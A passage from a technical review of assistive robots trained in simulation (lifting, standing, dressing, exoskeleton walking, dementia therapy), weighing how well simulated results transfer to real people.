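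AIREC's balance monitor caused a different problem. It tracks the zero-moment point, the place on the floor where the effects of the robot's weight and acceleration balance, and triggers an emergency stop if this point leaves a square 12 centimetres wide. If the robot's centre of mass is a metre above the floor, accelerating sideways at 0.6 metres per second squared moves the point by 1 × 0.6/9.81, or about 6 centimetres, enough to take it from the middle of the square to the edge. Miller and colleagues put the same limit into the simulator, with a penalty of 1,000 points for crossing it, and gave the policy the point's position as an input. This is their most thorough remedy, because the policy learned to stay within the real robot's limit.

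The simulated wheelchair couldn't move, and some policies pushed against it hard enough to tip over a real one while placing the person. The team enlarged the chair's invisible collision surfaces in the simulator so that the robot learned to keep clear of it. In the replays, the robot no longer touched the real chair.

The simulated scene also had to match the real one. Although the policy had trained with varied positions, a replay can't adjust to a bed that is a few centimetres out of place. The team modelled the simulated bed and wheelchair on the real ones, measured each part of the mannequin and approximated its shape with cylinders. This preparation is practical in a laboratory, but not for a caregiver who wants help getting someone out of bed.

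The last problem, which had no remedy, was that AIREC often stopped while lowering the mannequin into the seat. The robot stops when a motor's torque or a joint's position error exceeds a set limit. The paper lists only the other four problems in its main text and describes this one in an appendix.

Replays of the same motion sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Miller and colleagues give no counts, and they say that the demonstration shows the motion is physically possible, not that the full system works. The evidence from simulation and from the robot therefore supports quite different claims:

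| | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Policy reacts 30 times a second | Recorded motion, played at a third of the speed |
| Body | 11 to 33 kg, or 115 to 180 cm | One mannequin, 15 kg and 155 cm |
| Starting positions | Varied | Same as in the recorded simulation |
| Disturbances | Random pushes on the chest | None reported |
| Outcome | Similar lift in all five training runs | Successes and failures, not counted |

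The left-hand column contains the main reason for using reinforcement learning, which is that a policy can react when a body slips. To do this, the real AIREC would have to locate the person's shoulders, waist and thighs while its own arms hide some of them. Miller and colleagues consider touch sensors over the whole robot essential for this. The learned motion was still an achievement, because an expert controlling AIREC through a puppet-like device couldn't lift the mannequin reliably. The mannequin slipped faster than the expert could respond.

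AIREC isn't strong enough to lift most adults. Miller and colleagues estimate that holding a 50-kilogram person half a metre away would require about 375 newton-metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's motors are rated at 220. Their estimate appears to put the person's full weight on each arm, plus the arm's own 25 kilograms. If the two arms shared the person's weight equally, each shoulder would need about 245 newton-metres, which still exceeds the rating. Stronger motors exist, but Miller and colleagues regard safety as the more fundamental barrier, partly because it is still difficult to certify how learned controllers will behave.

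### Helping someone stand up

Unlike the mannequin, a person getting up from a chair leans forward, pushes with their legs and times their effort to the helper's. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the simulated person by reinforcement learning and the robot by imitation.

The simulated person earns rewards for realism, variety and taking part in the task. For realism, a second neural network learns to distinguish simulated movements from motion-capture recordings, and the reward rises when it can't. For variety, the software draws a random code at the start of each attempt and rewards movements that identify the code, so the person learns to stand up in different ways. The reward for taking part covers actions such as raising the head and keeping both feet on the floor. Without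 the realism reward, the simulated person adopted unnatural postures that exploited the other rewards.

For this task, six people gave twelve recorded demonstrations while a helper held two sticks in place of the robot's arms. Realism here means resemblance to those recordings, which does not guarantee resemblance to a patient. To represent weakness, Ban and colleagues cut the strength of the simulated joints to as little as a quarter of normal.

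A hand-written controller that was given the simulated person's exact position then helped that person stand many times, and the team kept 957 successful attempts. They trained the robot's policy to imitate these attempts using only what a real robot can sense, which is its own joint angles and a cloud of points on the person's body from depth cameras. In 300 new simulated cases, the policy got the person standing 95.7% of the time. It succeeded 74.0% of the time on a harder task, lifting someone and carrying them a short distance.

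For safety, the first real test used a mannequin. The robot's arms rose towards the armpits but didn't reliably get high enough to help someone stand. Ban and colleagues concluded that the policy needed fine-tuning on real data. A passive body can make a policy look better or worse than it is, and the mannequin may have contributed to the poor result because it couldn't lean or rise as the simulated person had.

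Fine-tuning used five real demonstrations totalling 6 minutes and 26 seconds, all with the same person receiving help. The policy then helped a different, able-bodied volunteer to stand, at reduced speed and with an operator ready to press an emergency stop. The paper reports no success rate for this test.

It is hard to tell how much the simulation contributed. The five demonstrations came from another hand-written controller, which could already help a person stand, and Ban and colleagues report no comparison with a policy trained on those demonstrations alone. The test also doesn't show that the robot gave enough support, because an able-bodied person can stand up without any. Ban and colleagues did check this in simulation by repeating 60 successful attempts but stopping the robot's lift partway, and the simulated person never managed to stand. They describe no such check with the volunteer,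 and the robot doesn't directly control how much force it applies.

### What a passive body can and can't reveal

Mannequin tests are good for finding mechanical faults, such as overloaded motors and arms that stop too low. A team can also repeat the same lift to check whether the motion is consistent before the robot lifts a person. These tests don't show whether the lift would cause pain.

In *It Worked on a Mannequin, But Not on a Human*, Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues tested a version of AIREC that rolled people from their back onto their side. The robot planned its motion from a model of the body instead of learning it. It turned all six mannequins. The team then tried it on seven people aged from their 20s to their 60s. Some reported pain when the robot pushed the shoulder and knee at the same time, so the team stopped using that version of the motion. Participants also complained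 that the robot's fingers caught on the shoulder and that it pressed the shoulder down during the turn.

The comparison is less direct than the title suggests. In the mannequin tests, the robot turned the knee by 30 degrees before lifting the shoulder, so those tests didn't include the motion that the team later abandoned. But trying that motion on a mannequin wouldn't have revealed the pain either.

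Force sensors help only if someone knows how much force is acceptable. In their bathing simulator, He and colleagues set the safety limits at 35% of published pain thresholds, or 35 newtons on the arm and 21 on the abdomen. Limits at 20% of the thresholds would have cut the best controller's rate of safe success from 56% to 35%, and limits at the thresholds themselves would have raised it to 72%. Tests on a mannequin can't show which limit is right for someone with fragile skin.

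Williams, Peiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* that most mannequins also lack realistic weight, softness and joints, and that a single mannequin can't represent the variety of human bodies. They trained a policy to roll an injured person over while keeping the spine straight, and tested it only in simulation, on five bodies scaled to real people's measurements. The policy completed 85.3% of the rolls, but only 70.2% also met the safety limits. A mannequin with a rigid trunk couldn't have shown whether a roll twisted the spine too far.

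One way to improve a mannequin is to make it resist movement. Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Twins*, built a motorised shoulder that moves freely within a chosen range and resists beyond it, with a torque proportional to how far the robot has pushed past the limit. Researchers can set a different range for each imagined patient. In nine test settings, the torque was within 0.09 newton-metres of the intended value. But the device's forces are scaled down, parts of it bend under heavy load, and it doesn't look enough like a shoulder for pose-recognition software. It also resists the same way every time, whereas a person who has been hurt may tense up before the next touch.

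Healthy volunteers can say what hurts, but researchers often ask them to behave like mannequins in other ways. *PrioriTouch* (2025) describes a bed-bathing test in which eight people with no visible mobility limitations practised acting as someone who had them. The researchers repeatedly reminded them to keep still during contact and asked them to speak up when it was uncomfortable. The test compared the comfort of two control methods, and seven of the eight preferred the new one, but this doesn't show how either method would feel to a patient with a different body. Health professionals in Matsumura and colleagues' study noted that patients who need frequent turning often have permanently stiffened joints or fragile skin, so a push that a volunteer finds uncomfortable could injure them.

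## Dressing and walking trials with healthy volunteers

In three studies at Carnegie Mellon University, a robot arm pulled sleeves onto volunteers nearly 1,500 times. All three started from a policy trained in simulation. The simulator gave a usable picture of the scene, but it couldn't produce realistic forces or moving arms, so the later studies had to get those from real people.

### Dressing with only a camera

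The robot in *One Policy to Dress Them All* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) has a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible surface. Software turns the measurements into a set of points in space, called a point cloud, and labels each point as arm, garment or gripper. The robot starts with the garment in its grip and has to pull the sleeve past the elbow and up to the shoulder.

The simulator combined five garments with 1,350 arm poses on bodies of different sizes. A single policy trained on all the poses at once learned badly, so Wang and colleagues divided the poses into 27 groups, trained a policy for each, and then trained one network to imitate all 27, a technique called distillation. In simulation, this raised the share of the upper arm that the sleeve covered from 34% to 68%.

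Point clouds transfer fairly well to the real world because they record shape but not colour or lighting. The software also averaged the points within cubes 6.25 centimetres wide, which removed fine detail that the simulator might get wrong. During training, it applied domain randomisation to what the robot observed, but not to how the cloth behaved. It randomly cropped, thinned and thickened the garment's outline and shifted the gripper's apparent position by up to 3 centimetres.

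Force is harder to simulate because a small error in position can change it a lot. If a taut sleeve pulls back with an extra 5 newtons for every centimetre of stretch, misplacing the elbow by one centimetre makes the simulated force wrong by 5 newtons but hardly changes the point cloud. The reward included a force penalty, but in simulator units that don't correspond to newtons. The penalty applied only above the force at which the simulated cloth began to pass through the arm, so it did as much to keep the simulation working as to protect the person.

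The policy succeeded in all 50 trials on a mannequin, where success meant covering a marker four fifths of the way up the upper arm. Seventeen people aged 19 to 29 then each held five poses with each of five garments, for a total of 425 trials, and the success rate fell to 57%. The mannequin had kept one easy pose, which explains part of the difference. But the robot also did worse with people who held a similar pose, perhaps because their arms varied in shape and moved slightly without their noticing.

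Simulation predicted upper-arm coverage more accurately than the mannequin tests did. With people, the sleeve covered 71% of the upper arm on average, close to the 68% in simulation. The poses and garments differed, so the match may be partly luck.

Real sleeves also caught on arms in a way that simulated ones didn't. The simulated cloth was stretchier and had less friction, so in simulation the robot could pull from too high above the arm and still finish dressing it. In the real trials, the easiest garment was a sleeveless vest, even though the robot hadn't trained on any vests. The hardest were two long-sleeved cardigans, one with a narrow opening and the other made of fabric that didn't stretch.

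Coverage of the whole arm averaged 86%, but this measure is easy to misread because a sleeve that gets stuck at the elbow still scores about 50%. In 85 matched trials, a policy trained without distillation covered 63% of the arm on average but succeeded only once.

### Learning about force from people

Clegg and colleagues dealt with force by tuning their simulated cloth to match one real gown. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, point out that large errors remain after such tuning when the cloth deforms in ways the tuning data didn't include. They kept the visual policy trained in simulation but trained a separate force model entirely on real measurements.

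The measurements came from 264 trials with 11 people aged 22 to 50. The model receives the current point cloud, the last five force readings and a possible action, and predicts the force at the next step. At each step, the robot then solves a small problem:

choose the action a that maximises π(a | o), subject to f̂(o, F, a) ≤ 5.4 newtons

Here π(a | o) is the probability the visual policy assigns to action a given observation o, F is the list of recent forces, and f̂ is the predicted force. In practice, the robot draws a batch of actions, discards those whose predicted force is too high, and takes the remaining action that is most likely under the visual policy. At about 4% of steps, no action passed, and the robot took the one with the lowest predicted force.

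Sun and colleagues tested this on ten new people aged 19 to 36, in 240 trials divided equally among three methods. The garment covered 81% of the arm with the force filter, compared with 71% with the visual policy alone. Averaged over all steps, the force exceeded the limit by 0.09 newtons with the filter and by 0.3 to 0.4 newtons with the other two methods.

The filter made the robot better at dressing real people, even though it restricted what the robot could do. High force usually means a caught sleeve, so a robot that avoids high force also avoids getting stuck. In an earlier simulation test, where Sun and colleagues moved the policy from one simulator setting to another, the filter had slightly reduced coverage, from 77% to 74%, presumably because simulated sleeves seldom catch. A developer who relied on that test would have wrongly expected the filter to make dressing slightly worse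 with real people.

The force model's average error was about eight times larger for new people than for those in its training data, but still only 0.05 newtons. This is good evidence that the model generalises to other fairly young adults who wear short-sleeved T-shirts and hold still. Sun and colleagues expect a model trained on older people to work for older people too, but have not yet tested this. The 5.4-newton limit was based on the forces in earlier successful trials, and it applies at the robot's wrist, not on the skin.

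### Adding arm movement

Most of Wang and colleagues' healthy participants had sore arms after holding them out for 30 trials of a minute or two each. Many people who need help with dressing couldn't hold the pose at all.

A still arm also makes dressing much easier for the robot. In the first two studies, the camera recorded the whole arm before the sleeve covered it, and the policy kept using that recording, which goes out of date once the arm moves. Wang and colleagues briefly tested movement with one participant. The robot succeeded when the shoulder or elbow moved by 5 degrees but failed when the elbow bent inwards by 10 degrees. It also succeeded in four other trials in which the participant kept moving the arm by up to 10 centimetres.

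Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, set out to handle larger movements. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They trained a new policy in simulation that received only the visible part of the arm. The simulated arms still didn't move, because the cloth simulation became unstable when they did. From more than 8,000 simulated attempts, the team kept 2,514 that covered at least 70% of the upper arm without turning too early at the elbow. A further network learned to imitate these.
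2. The resulting policy dressed eight people aged 21 to 29. Each did 24 trials, with three garments and eight arm movements, which gave 192 recordings of point clouds and forces.
3. The recordings needed rewards. A simulator can calculate how far a sleeve has travelled, but a camera can't measure this directly. The team therefore gave pairs of images to a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both pictures and text, and asked which image was closer to a successfully dressed arm. They combined 4,000 of its answers with 4,000 labels that simply preferred the later image in a trial. A network then learned a reward from these preferences.
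4. The policy trained further on the recordings by offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored data and tries nothing new on people. Roughly speaking, it favours recorded actions that led to more reward than usual in similar situations. The policy now also received the force at the gripper.
5. Twelve people aged 21 to 39 tested the result in 264 trials, with two long-sleeved garments that hadn't appeared in the recordings. The new policy controlled 168 of the trials. The original visual policy and Sun and colleagues' force filter controlled 48 each.

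The two kinds of label in step 3 have different weaknesses. The later image is usually better when dressing goes well, but not when the sleeve has caught. The vision-language model can recognise a failed trial, but its answers are inconsistent when two images look alike. The reward network turns both kinds into a score r for each moment, using the rule

P(i preferred to j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ))

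A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. In a small check with three people, the policy trained on both kinds of label covered 73% of the upper arm, compared with 66% for the policy trained only on the model's answers and 61% for the one trained only on the time-based labels.

Force affects the policy in two ways. During training, Hao and colleagues subtracted a penalty of 0.1 × min(1, f/8)² from the reward, where f is the force in newtons. The penalty stops growing at 8 newtons, so a pull of 17 newtons lowers the reward no more than a pull of 8. A separate rule ended any trial in which the force exceeded 18 newtons, compared with 15 in Sun and colleagues' study. While the robot is working, the force reading also rescales and shifts the features that the network extracts from the point cloud, so the same view can lead to a different movement when the sleeve is taut.

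Over the 168 trials, the sleeve covered an average of 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. Wang and colleagues reported a 57% success rate, but Hao and colleagues give no equivalent figure, so it's unclear how often the sleeve reached the shoulder in these trials. Coverage was similar in the two studies, but the later one involved moving arms and more difficult garments, so performance may still have improved.

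In 48 comparisons that used the same movements and garments for each method, the new policy covered more of the arm than either alternative. Participants typically agreed that it had dressed them successfully, used appropriate force, felt comfortable and coped with their movements. Their ratings of the other two methods ranged from neutral to mild agreement. All the differences were statistically significant except one. The new policy was not rated significantly higher than the original visual policy for coping with arm movement. The study set out to improve this ability, but 48 ratings per method may be too few to detect a modest difference.

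### How much the simulation contributed

A test between two simulators gives a clearer idea of where the improvement came from. Hao and colleagues took the policy trained in one simulator and ran it in a version of Assistive Gym, which has different cloth behaviour and can move the simulated arm. They fine-tuned it there on 204 recorded attempts with one body size, then tested it on four body sizes, 14 movements and three garments. These are the shares of the upper arm that each method covered, over 1,680 trials per method:

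| Method | Upper arm covered |
|---|---|
| Original policy, no fine-tuning | 0.36 |
| Original policy with a force filter | 0.37 |
| New policy trained only on the 204 attempts | 0.49 |
| Original policy fine-tuned without force readings | 0.44 |
| Original policy fine-tuned with force readings | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning on the 204 attempts raised coverage from 0.36 to 0.64, but using them without first training in simulation gave only 0.49. The force filter had worked well on still arms but added almost nothing here. It predicts the effect of the robot's next action, which is difficult when the arm may have moved by then.

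The second simulator doesn't model cloth on moving arms accurately either, so the test shows that the method can adapt to an unfamiliar environment, but not that it would achieve the same coverage in the real world.

### Are mimicked movements like tremor or spasticity?

Hao and colleagues intended the arm movements as a stress test for unpredictable behaviour such as tremor, spasticity and changes of posture. Participants copied six of the movements from a video and made up the seventh. Coverage in the real trials varied a good deal between them:

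| Movement | Upper arm covered | Whole arm covered |
|---|---|---|
| Waving | 87% | 93% |
| Using a phone | 86% | 92% |
| Taking a bottle | 84% | 92% |
| Rubbing the nose | 74% | 84% |
| Improvised movement | 74% | 86% |
| Scratching the head | 73% | 86% |
| Lowering the arm | 40% | 60% |

Most of these are movements a restless but healthy person might make while getting dressed, and the study is good evidence about dressing such a person. The improvised movements are especially useful because the designers didn't choose them. Either three or four of the seven were new to the policy; the paper gives both numbers.

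Tremor is much faster. In Parkinson's disease, it usually repeats about four to six times a second, whereas this robot took about a second over each step, so it couldn't follow the tremor. The researchers had also asked participants to move more slowly than usual for the training recordings. The robot might not need to follow a tremor if the tremor is small and the sleeve is wide, but rapid shaking could still make the cloth catch or disturb the force readings. Simulated dyskinesia didn't disrupt Clegg and colleagues' policy, but that policy acted a hundred times a second.

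Spasticity is involuntary muscle tightness that resists stretching, usually more strongly when the stretch is faster. A volunteer can stiffen an arm on purpose but can't reproduce the reflex. Lowering the arm probably came closest, because some participants pulled the sleeve and the gripper down with considerable force, and it had by far the worst result. In one failure described in the paper's appendix, the garment caught beneath the elbow as the arm went down. Hao and colleagues suggest two causes: the sleeve hid almost the whole arm from the camera, and the looser or stretchier garments in the training recordings may not have produced such high forces. The result is a reason to doubt that the robot would cope with a spastic arm, although it doesn't isolate the effect of force.

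The other failure in the appendix happened while the participant was scratching their head. The stretched garment hid the elbow, and the robot turned inwards while the sleeve was still on the forearm. By the time the arm returned, the gripper had moved in front of the body and couldn't easily recover.

The task was also easier because participants began with an arm held out within the robot's reach, and moved mainly after the hand was inside the sleeve. Someone whose elbow is permanently bent may be unable to start in that position. Before trying the robot on patients, researchers could replay recordings of patients' movements on a motorised arm. This would test the robot against the timing of a real tremor, but would reproduce spasticity only if the arm also resisted being moved as a patient's muscles do.

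### Bathing one arm and putting on a coat

Ye and colleagues tested their RCareWorld simulator with a robot that wipes a person's arm. They trained the robot on Natalia, an avatar with a spinal cord injury, then tested it on one real person, chosen for having similar body measurements. The paper doesn't describe this person as having a disability.

The user lay on a bed with printed markers on the left shoulder and elbow so a camera on the robot's wrist could find them. Coloured gel on the skin represented dirt. Before training, Ye and colleagues set the permitted force to the range this user found comfortable, up to 20 newtons. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the elbow while keeping its force within that range, regardless of how much gel it removed.

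The robot succeeded in four trials out of five, compared with 99% in simulation. Five trials are too few to tell whether performance dropped, since four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Ye and colleagues also left out failures in which the camera misread the markers. The result shows that the wiping motion can transfer to a real arm of the right size, but it provides no evidence about someone with Natalia's injury, who might not feel excessive pressure or be able to move away from it.

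A coat is harder to put on than a single sleeve, because the first sleeve restricts where the second can go. Liu, Han and Wang (2026), in *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation*, use simulation differently from the other dressing studies. Their robot runs a cloth simulator while it works, instead of using a dressing policy trained by reinforcement learning. The robot uses the simulator to calculate how a small movement of either gripper would move the sleeves, and keeps correcting the simulated coat with data from two cameras. It puts on the first sleeve, uses the coat to draw the person's arms closer together, and then puts on the second.

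This requires a very fast simulator. For a coat hanging freely, a standard method took 0.35 seconds to calculate each hundredth of a second of motion, while the new one took 0.03 seconds. A coarser model of the coat then made the simulation faster than real time. Some parts of the system still learned from simulated people. To predict arm movements, for example, the software trained on 2,000 simulated dressing sequences with a passive person and 2,000 with an active one.

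In a study by Liu and colleagues, a robot put a coat on a dummy, then used two different coats to dress people who were standing or sitting. In some demonstrations the person passively followed the coat, and in others they turned and reached for the sleeves. The researchers give neither the number of participants nor a success rate, so the study shows only that the method can work.

Constantly correcting the coat's position using cameras should stop position errors from building up. It is less effective against errors in force, because the forces that Liu and colleagues report come from the simulated cloth, and the controller tries to keep dressing safe by limiting how far that simulated cloth stretches. Sun and colleagues' objection to simulated force applies here too, and it matters more than in the single-sleeve studies because the robot deliberately uses the coat to move the person, which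 could hurt someone with a stiff or painful shoulder.

### An exoskeleton trained without human experiments

The strongest positive result for training in simulation comes from walking. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (*Nature*, 2024), Luo, Jiang and colleagues trained the controller of a hip exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps swing the thighs. Designers usually tune such devices by having each wearer walk for half an hour or more while equipment measures their breathing.

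Luo and colleagues replaced those sessions with a simulated person who has 208 muscles. They trained three neural networks together: one to imitate recorded human movement, one to coordinate the muscles, and one to control the exoskeleton. The reward rose as the muscles worked less. The recordings came from one person and lasted ten seconds for each of three activities. The team varied the properties of the simulated body to help the controller suit other people. Training took eight hours on one graphics card.

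The finished controller needs only a motion sensor on each thigh. A hundred times a second, it calculates how hard the motor should turn from the thigh's current angle and speed and the readings from the previous 0.03 seconds. Nobody has to program it to recognise whether the wearer is walking, running or climbing stairs.

Luo and colleagues ran the controller on a real exoskeleton with no further training. For each activity, they measured how much energy eight able-bodied people used with the device on, with its assistance off, and without the device:

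| Activity | Without device (W/kg) | With assistance (W/kg) | Average saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.25 m/s | 2.91 | 2.19 | 24.3% | 19.9–30.8% |
| Running at 2 m/s | 8.25 | 7.19 | 13.1% | 7.6–20.8% |
| Climbing stairs | 5.54 | 4.66 | 15.4% | 8.7–25.7% |

Every participant saved energy in every activity they tried, despite carrying the device. One participant went from walking to running to climbing stairs without anyone changing the settings. This zero-shot transfer was far more successful than the transfer in the dressing studies.

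However, other researchers dispute the result. Luo and colleagues believed their savings were the largest ever reported for portable hip exoskeletons. In a 2026 response, *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*, Collins, De Groote and eight colleagues call the framework ambitious but treat its reported results as unconfirmed. Two of the original authors are inventors on related intellectual property, and one of them has a stake in a company. None of this shows that the measurements are wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable.

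Two other studies offer some support for the approach, though neither repeats the experiment. Park, Song and Kang (2026) also trained a hip-exoskeleton policy wholly in simulation and ran it on a real device. In simulation, the policy reduced average muscle activity by up to 3.4% and positive joint power by up to 7.0%. Neither figure measures energy use, so they can't confirm or contradict a saving of 24%. In *Testing Simulated Assistance Strategies on a Hip Knee Ankle Exoskeleton*, assistance designed in simulation reduced the energy use of one experienced wearer, but the measured results differed substantially from the predicted ones. Simulation can therefore plausibly find useful assistance for walking, but the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

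### Why walking may transfer better than dressing

Walking is repetitive, so if the motor pushes slightly too early, a healthy person can absorb the error and take another step. In dressing, a caught sleeve usually stays caught until the robot detects the snag and backs out. In the theory described earlier, the same 5% error in a simulator did far less damage when the person could recover at the next step than when they couldn't.

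The exoskeleton also gets better sensor data than the dressing robot. Its sensors move with the thighs and measure the same quantities the controller received in training, with small errors when the straps slip. The dressing robot has to locate the elbow, but the sleeve covers it just when the robot needs to turn.

Contact is also simpler to simulate for an exoskeleton than for clothing. An exoskeleton stays strapped to the same parts of the body, so Luo and colleagues could represent the connection as a spring, whereas a sleeve slides, folds and stretches, and the skin it touches keeps changing.

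The simulated person's motives are also more realistic. Luo and colleagues trained the person and the robot together towards a common goal. Assuming a common goal is questionable in Assistive Gym, because someone being dressed may also want to do something else, such as scratch their nose. A healthy walker probably does want to move normally with less effort, and the recorded movements keep the simulated gait close to a human one.

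A 24% energy saving and 85% coverage of an arm aren't enough by themselves to tell which simulator was more accurate, because the two kinds of robot have different amounts of work to do. The volunteers could already walk, so a mediocre exoskeleton policy would only make their energy saving smaller, while a mediocre dressing policy leaves someone with a sleeve stuck at the elbow.

Much of walking's advantage depends on the walker being healthy. A badly timed push may cause a fall in someone who can't correct for it, and an impaired gait can differ greatly from the recordings. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their controller isn't directly suitable for people with gait impairments or amputations, though they think the method could be adapted by simulating those conditions. Simulation is needed because people with impaired mobility can rarely manage the hours of walking that conventional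 tuning requires, as Leem, Lee and colleagues point out in *Exo-plore* (2026), a framework for tuning hip exoskeletons in simulation.

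## Trials with the people the robots are meant for

None of the trials of simulation-trained policies described so far reports a participant with the condition the robot is designed for. This is common. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) reviewed 87 papers with user studies of mobile robots or robot arms for people with disabilities. Half involved no disabled participants, and about a quarter involved both disabled and nondisabled people. The review leaves out rehabilitation robots, so these figures don't cover devices that help people relearn to walk after a stroke.

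Nearly all the studies that asked what a robot should do included disabled people, but most of the studies that tested a robot did not. Some researchers called their tests with nondisabled people preliminary, which suggests that tests with the target users would follow, but the reviewers found only a few such follow-ups. The evidence on dressing is particularly weak. Many people need help with it, yet the review lists only six papers that tested a dressing robot, and all six tested a particular function rather than a whole system.

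Researchers often ask nondisabled people to imitate a disability instead. In the reviewed papers, participants wore blindfolds or braces, or fell over on purpose to represent older people. Nanavati and colleagues accept this as a quick way to test what a robot can do, but say a study with the target users should always accompany it. They quote an earlier paper's remark that half an hour in a blindfold can't convey what living with a visual impairment for 40 years is like. Someone who has lived with an impairment for decades also has habits and techniques that a volunteer doesn't know.

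### CARESSER: practising on a model of each patient

CARESSER is an exception because its robot learned from simulated patients and then worked with real ones. *Introducing CARESSER* (Andriella, Torras and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the system at Fundació ACE, a dementia centre in Barcelona. Twenty-two people with an average age of 74 completed the study. Twelve had mild dementia and ten had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia.

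The task is a harder version of the sorting exercise in the group's earlier simulator. The patient has to find five of fifteen numbered tokens and put them in order, for example the odd numbers from highest to lowest. An electronic board detects every move. The robot, a TIAGo with one arm and a screen for a face, can give seven levels of help: tell the patient it is their turn, encourage them, repeat the rule, point to the right row, point to the right area, point to the token, or hand it over.

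The group's earlier simulator had no option to repeat the rule of the exercise. The researchers added one after watching a therapist work with 11 patients, because those with dementia very often forgot what the exercise was. In the robot trial, repeating the rule was the most effective help for a patient who was stuck. More training in the old simulator could not have taught the robot to do this, because a policy can only choose among the actions its designers provide.

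The robot learned how to help each patient in six steps:

1. The therapist filled in a questionnaire about the patient, scoring from 0 to 5 how likely various events were, such as a correct move on the second attempt.
2. The patient did six exercises with the therapist. The board recorded the moves, and an experimenter labelled the help the therapist gave.
3. The software combined the answers and recordings into two sets of probabilities, one for how the patient responds to help and one for how the therapist chooses it.
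4. A simulator called GOAL ran these two models together to generate practice episodes.
5. The software learned a policy from the episodes by inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. The software then calculated the best policy for that reward.
6. A week later, the patient did six exercises with the robot. After each one, the software updated the probabilities and repeated steps 4 and 5.

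Because the robot copies one therapist's priorities, nobody had to decide how many points to deduct for a hint, which was the weak point of the dementia simulators described earlier. However, the robot will also copy that therapist's mistakes.

### What the simulator and the real data each contributed

The simulator was meant to make up for a shortage of data. The policy distinguishes 36 situations, defined by the stage of the exercise, the number of attempts at the current token, and the result of the last move. With seven levels of help, there are 252 combinations. Six exercises with the therapist produced about 69 moves per patient, so most combinations would have come up rarely or never. The questionnaire supplied rough estimates for these combinations, and the simulator used them to generate complete exercises.

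The patient model also has to be simple. It calculates the chance of each kind of move by multiplying separate probabilities:

Pr(move | help, attempt, stage) ∝ Pr(move | help) × Pr(attempt | move) × Pr(stage | move)

Under this formula, a given hint multiplies the odds of a correct move by the same factor at every stage of the exercise. This is a reasonable simplification with so little data, but the formula cannot represent a patient for whom pointing works well at first and stops working as they tire.

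The real data changed the model quickly. After each exercise with the robot, the software computed

new probability = 0.4 × old probability + 0.6 × frequency in the latest exercise

By the sixth exercise, after five updates, the original data from the therapist's sessions had a weight of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The latest exercise always had a weight of 60%, although it usually contained only nine or ten moves. This weighting lets the robot respond to a patient who is having a bad day, but the robot may also respond to a few unlucky moves. The robot's policies differed more from patient to patient than the therapist's did, which Andriella and colleagues interpret as personalisation. Some of the difference could be noise from such small samples.

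The therapist's sessions also set the target. The robot aimed to keep each patient's performance near its earlier average, on the theory that people learn best when a task is neither too easy nor too hard. If the simulated patient did much better than that average, the simulator shifted towards less help, and if they did much worse, it shifted towards more.

### Results over six sessions

The therapist sat behind the patient and rated each of the robot's choices of help from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.51 in the first session and 4.13, 4.38, 4.46, 4.78 and 4.77 in the next five. The first session's rating is the best evidence about the policy the robot had learned before it worked with the patient. That policy was acceptable on the whole but clearly worse than the later ones.

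The other results compare the robot with the therapist. A perfect exercise takes five attempts.

| | Therapist | Robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per exercise | 11.55 | 9.42 | 10.68 |
| Variation across a patient's six exercises (standard deviation) | 2.34 | 1.73 | not reported |
| Share of help that pointed at the board or handed over a token | 41% | 34% | not reported |
| Mental demand, as rated by patients from 1 to 10 | 5.15 | 6.27 | not applicable |

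The robot chose its help without anyone controlling it, and the results with real patients were encouraging. They made fewer mistakes with the robot, although it gave less specific help. They also found the exercise more mentally demanding, but not significantly more frustrating.

The comparison with the therapist is less convincing, because every patient worked with the therapist first. Andriella and colleagues think practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the patients had memory problems, a week had passed, and they already did similar exercises in their daily therapy. But people with mild impairments can still get better at a task, and each patient had already done this one six times. The novelty of the robot may also have helped. The therapist seems to have tired as well, because patients who saw him in the morning did better than those who saw him in the afternoon.

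One therapist filled in the questionnaires, gave the demonstrations, helped design the robot's behaviour and rated the result. Using the same person throughout makes sense for testing whether the robot could match his preferences, but another therapist might have disagreed with his choices. He didn't know the hypotheses, but he knew which session he was rating.

Andriella and colleagues conclude that the simulator estimated patients' performance accurately, because its average didn't differ significantly from the real one (p = 0.17). With 22 patients, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of accuracy. The published statistics are compatible with the simulator's average being anywhere from about half an attempt too low to three attempts too high, and an error of three attempts would be larger than the difference between the robot and the therapist. The simulator also reran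 with different settings until the simulated patient's performance came close to the expected level, so part of the agreement comes from this adjustment.

The study had no comparison group whose robot learned without the simulator or followed a fixed rule, such as giving slightly more help after each mistake. It therefore shows that a system with a simulator can work with patients, but not how much the simulator helped. A robot that used only the questionnaire and the therapist's average habits might have done nearly as well.

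Each of the six sessions was a single exercise, and a patient did all six in one sitting of about an hour, with breaks of a few minutes. The study can't show whether patients would still cooperate after a month, or whether the exercises improved their memory. It also excluded people with severe apathy or severe psychiatric symptoms, so it provides no evidence about angry or withdrawn people like those Yuan and colleagues simulated.

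### Moving a policy between groups of users

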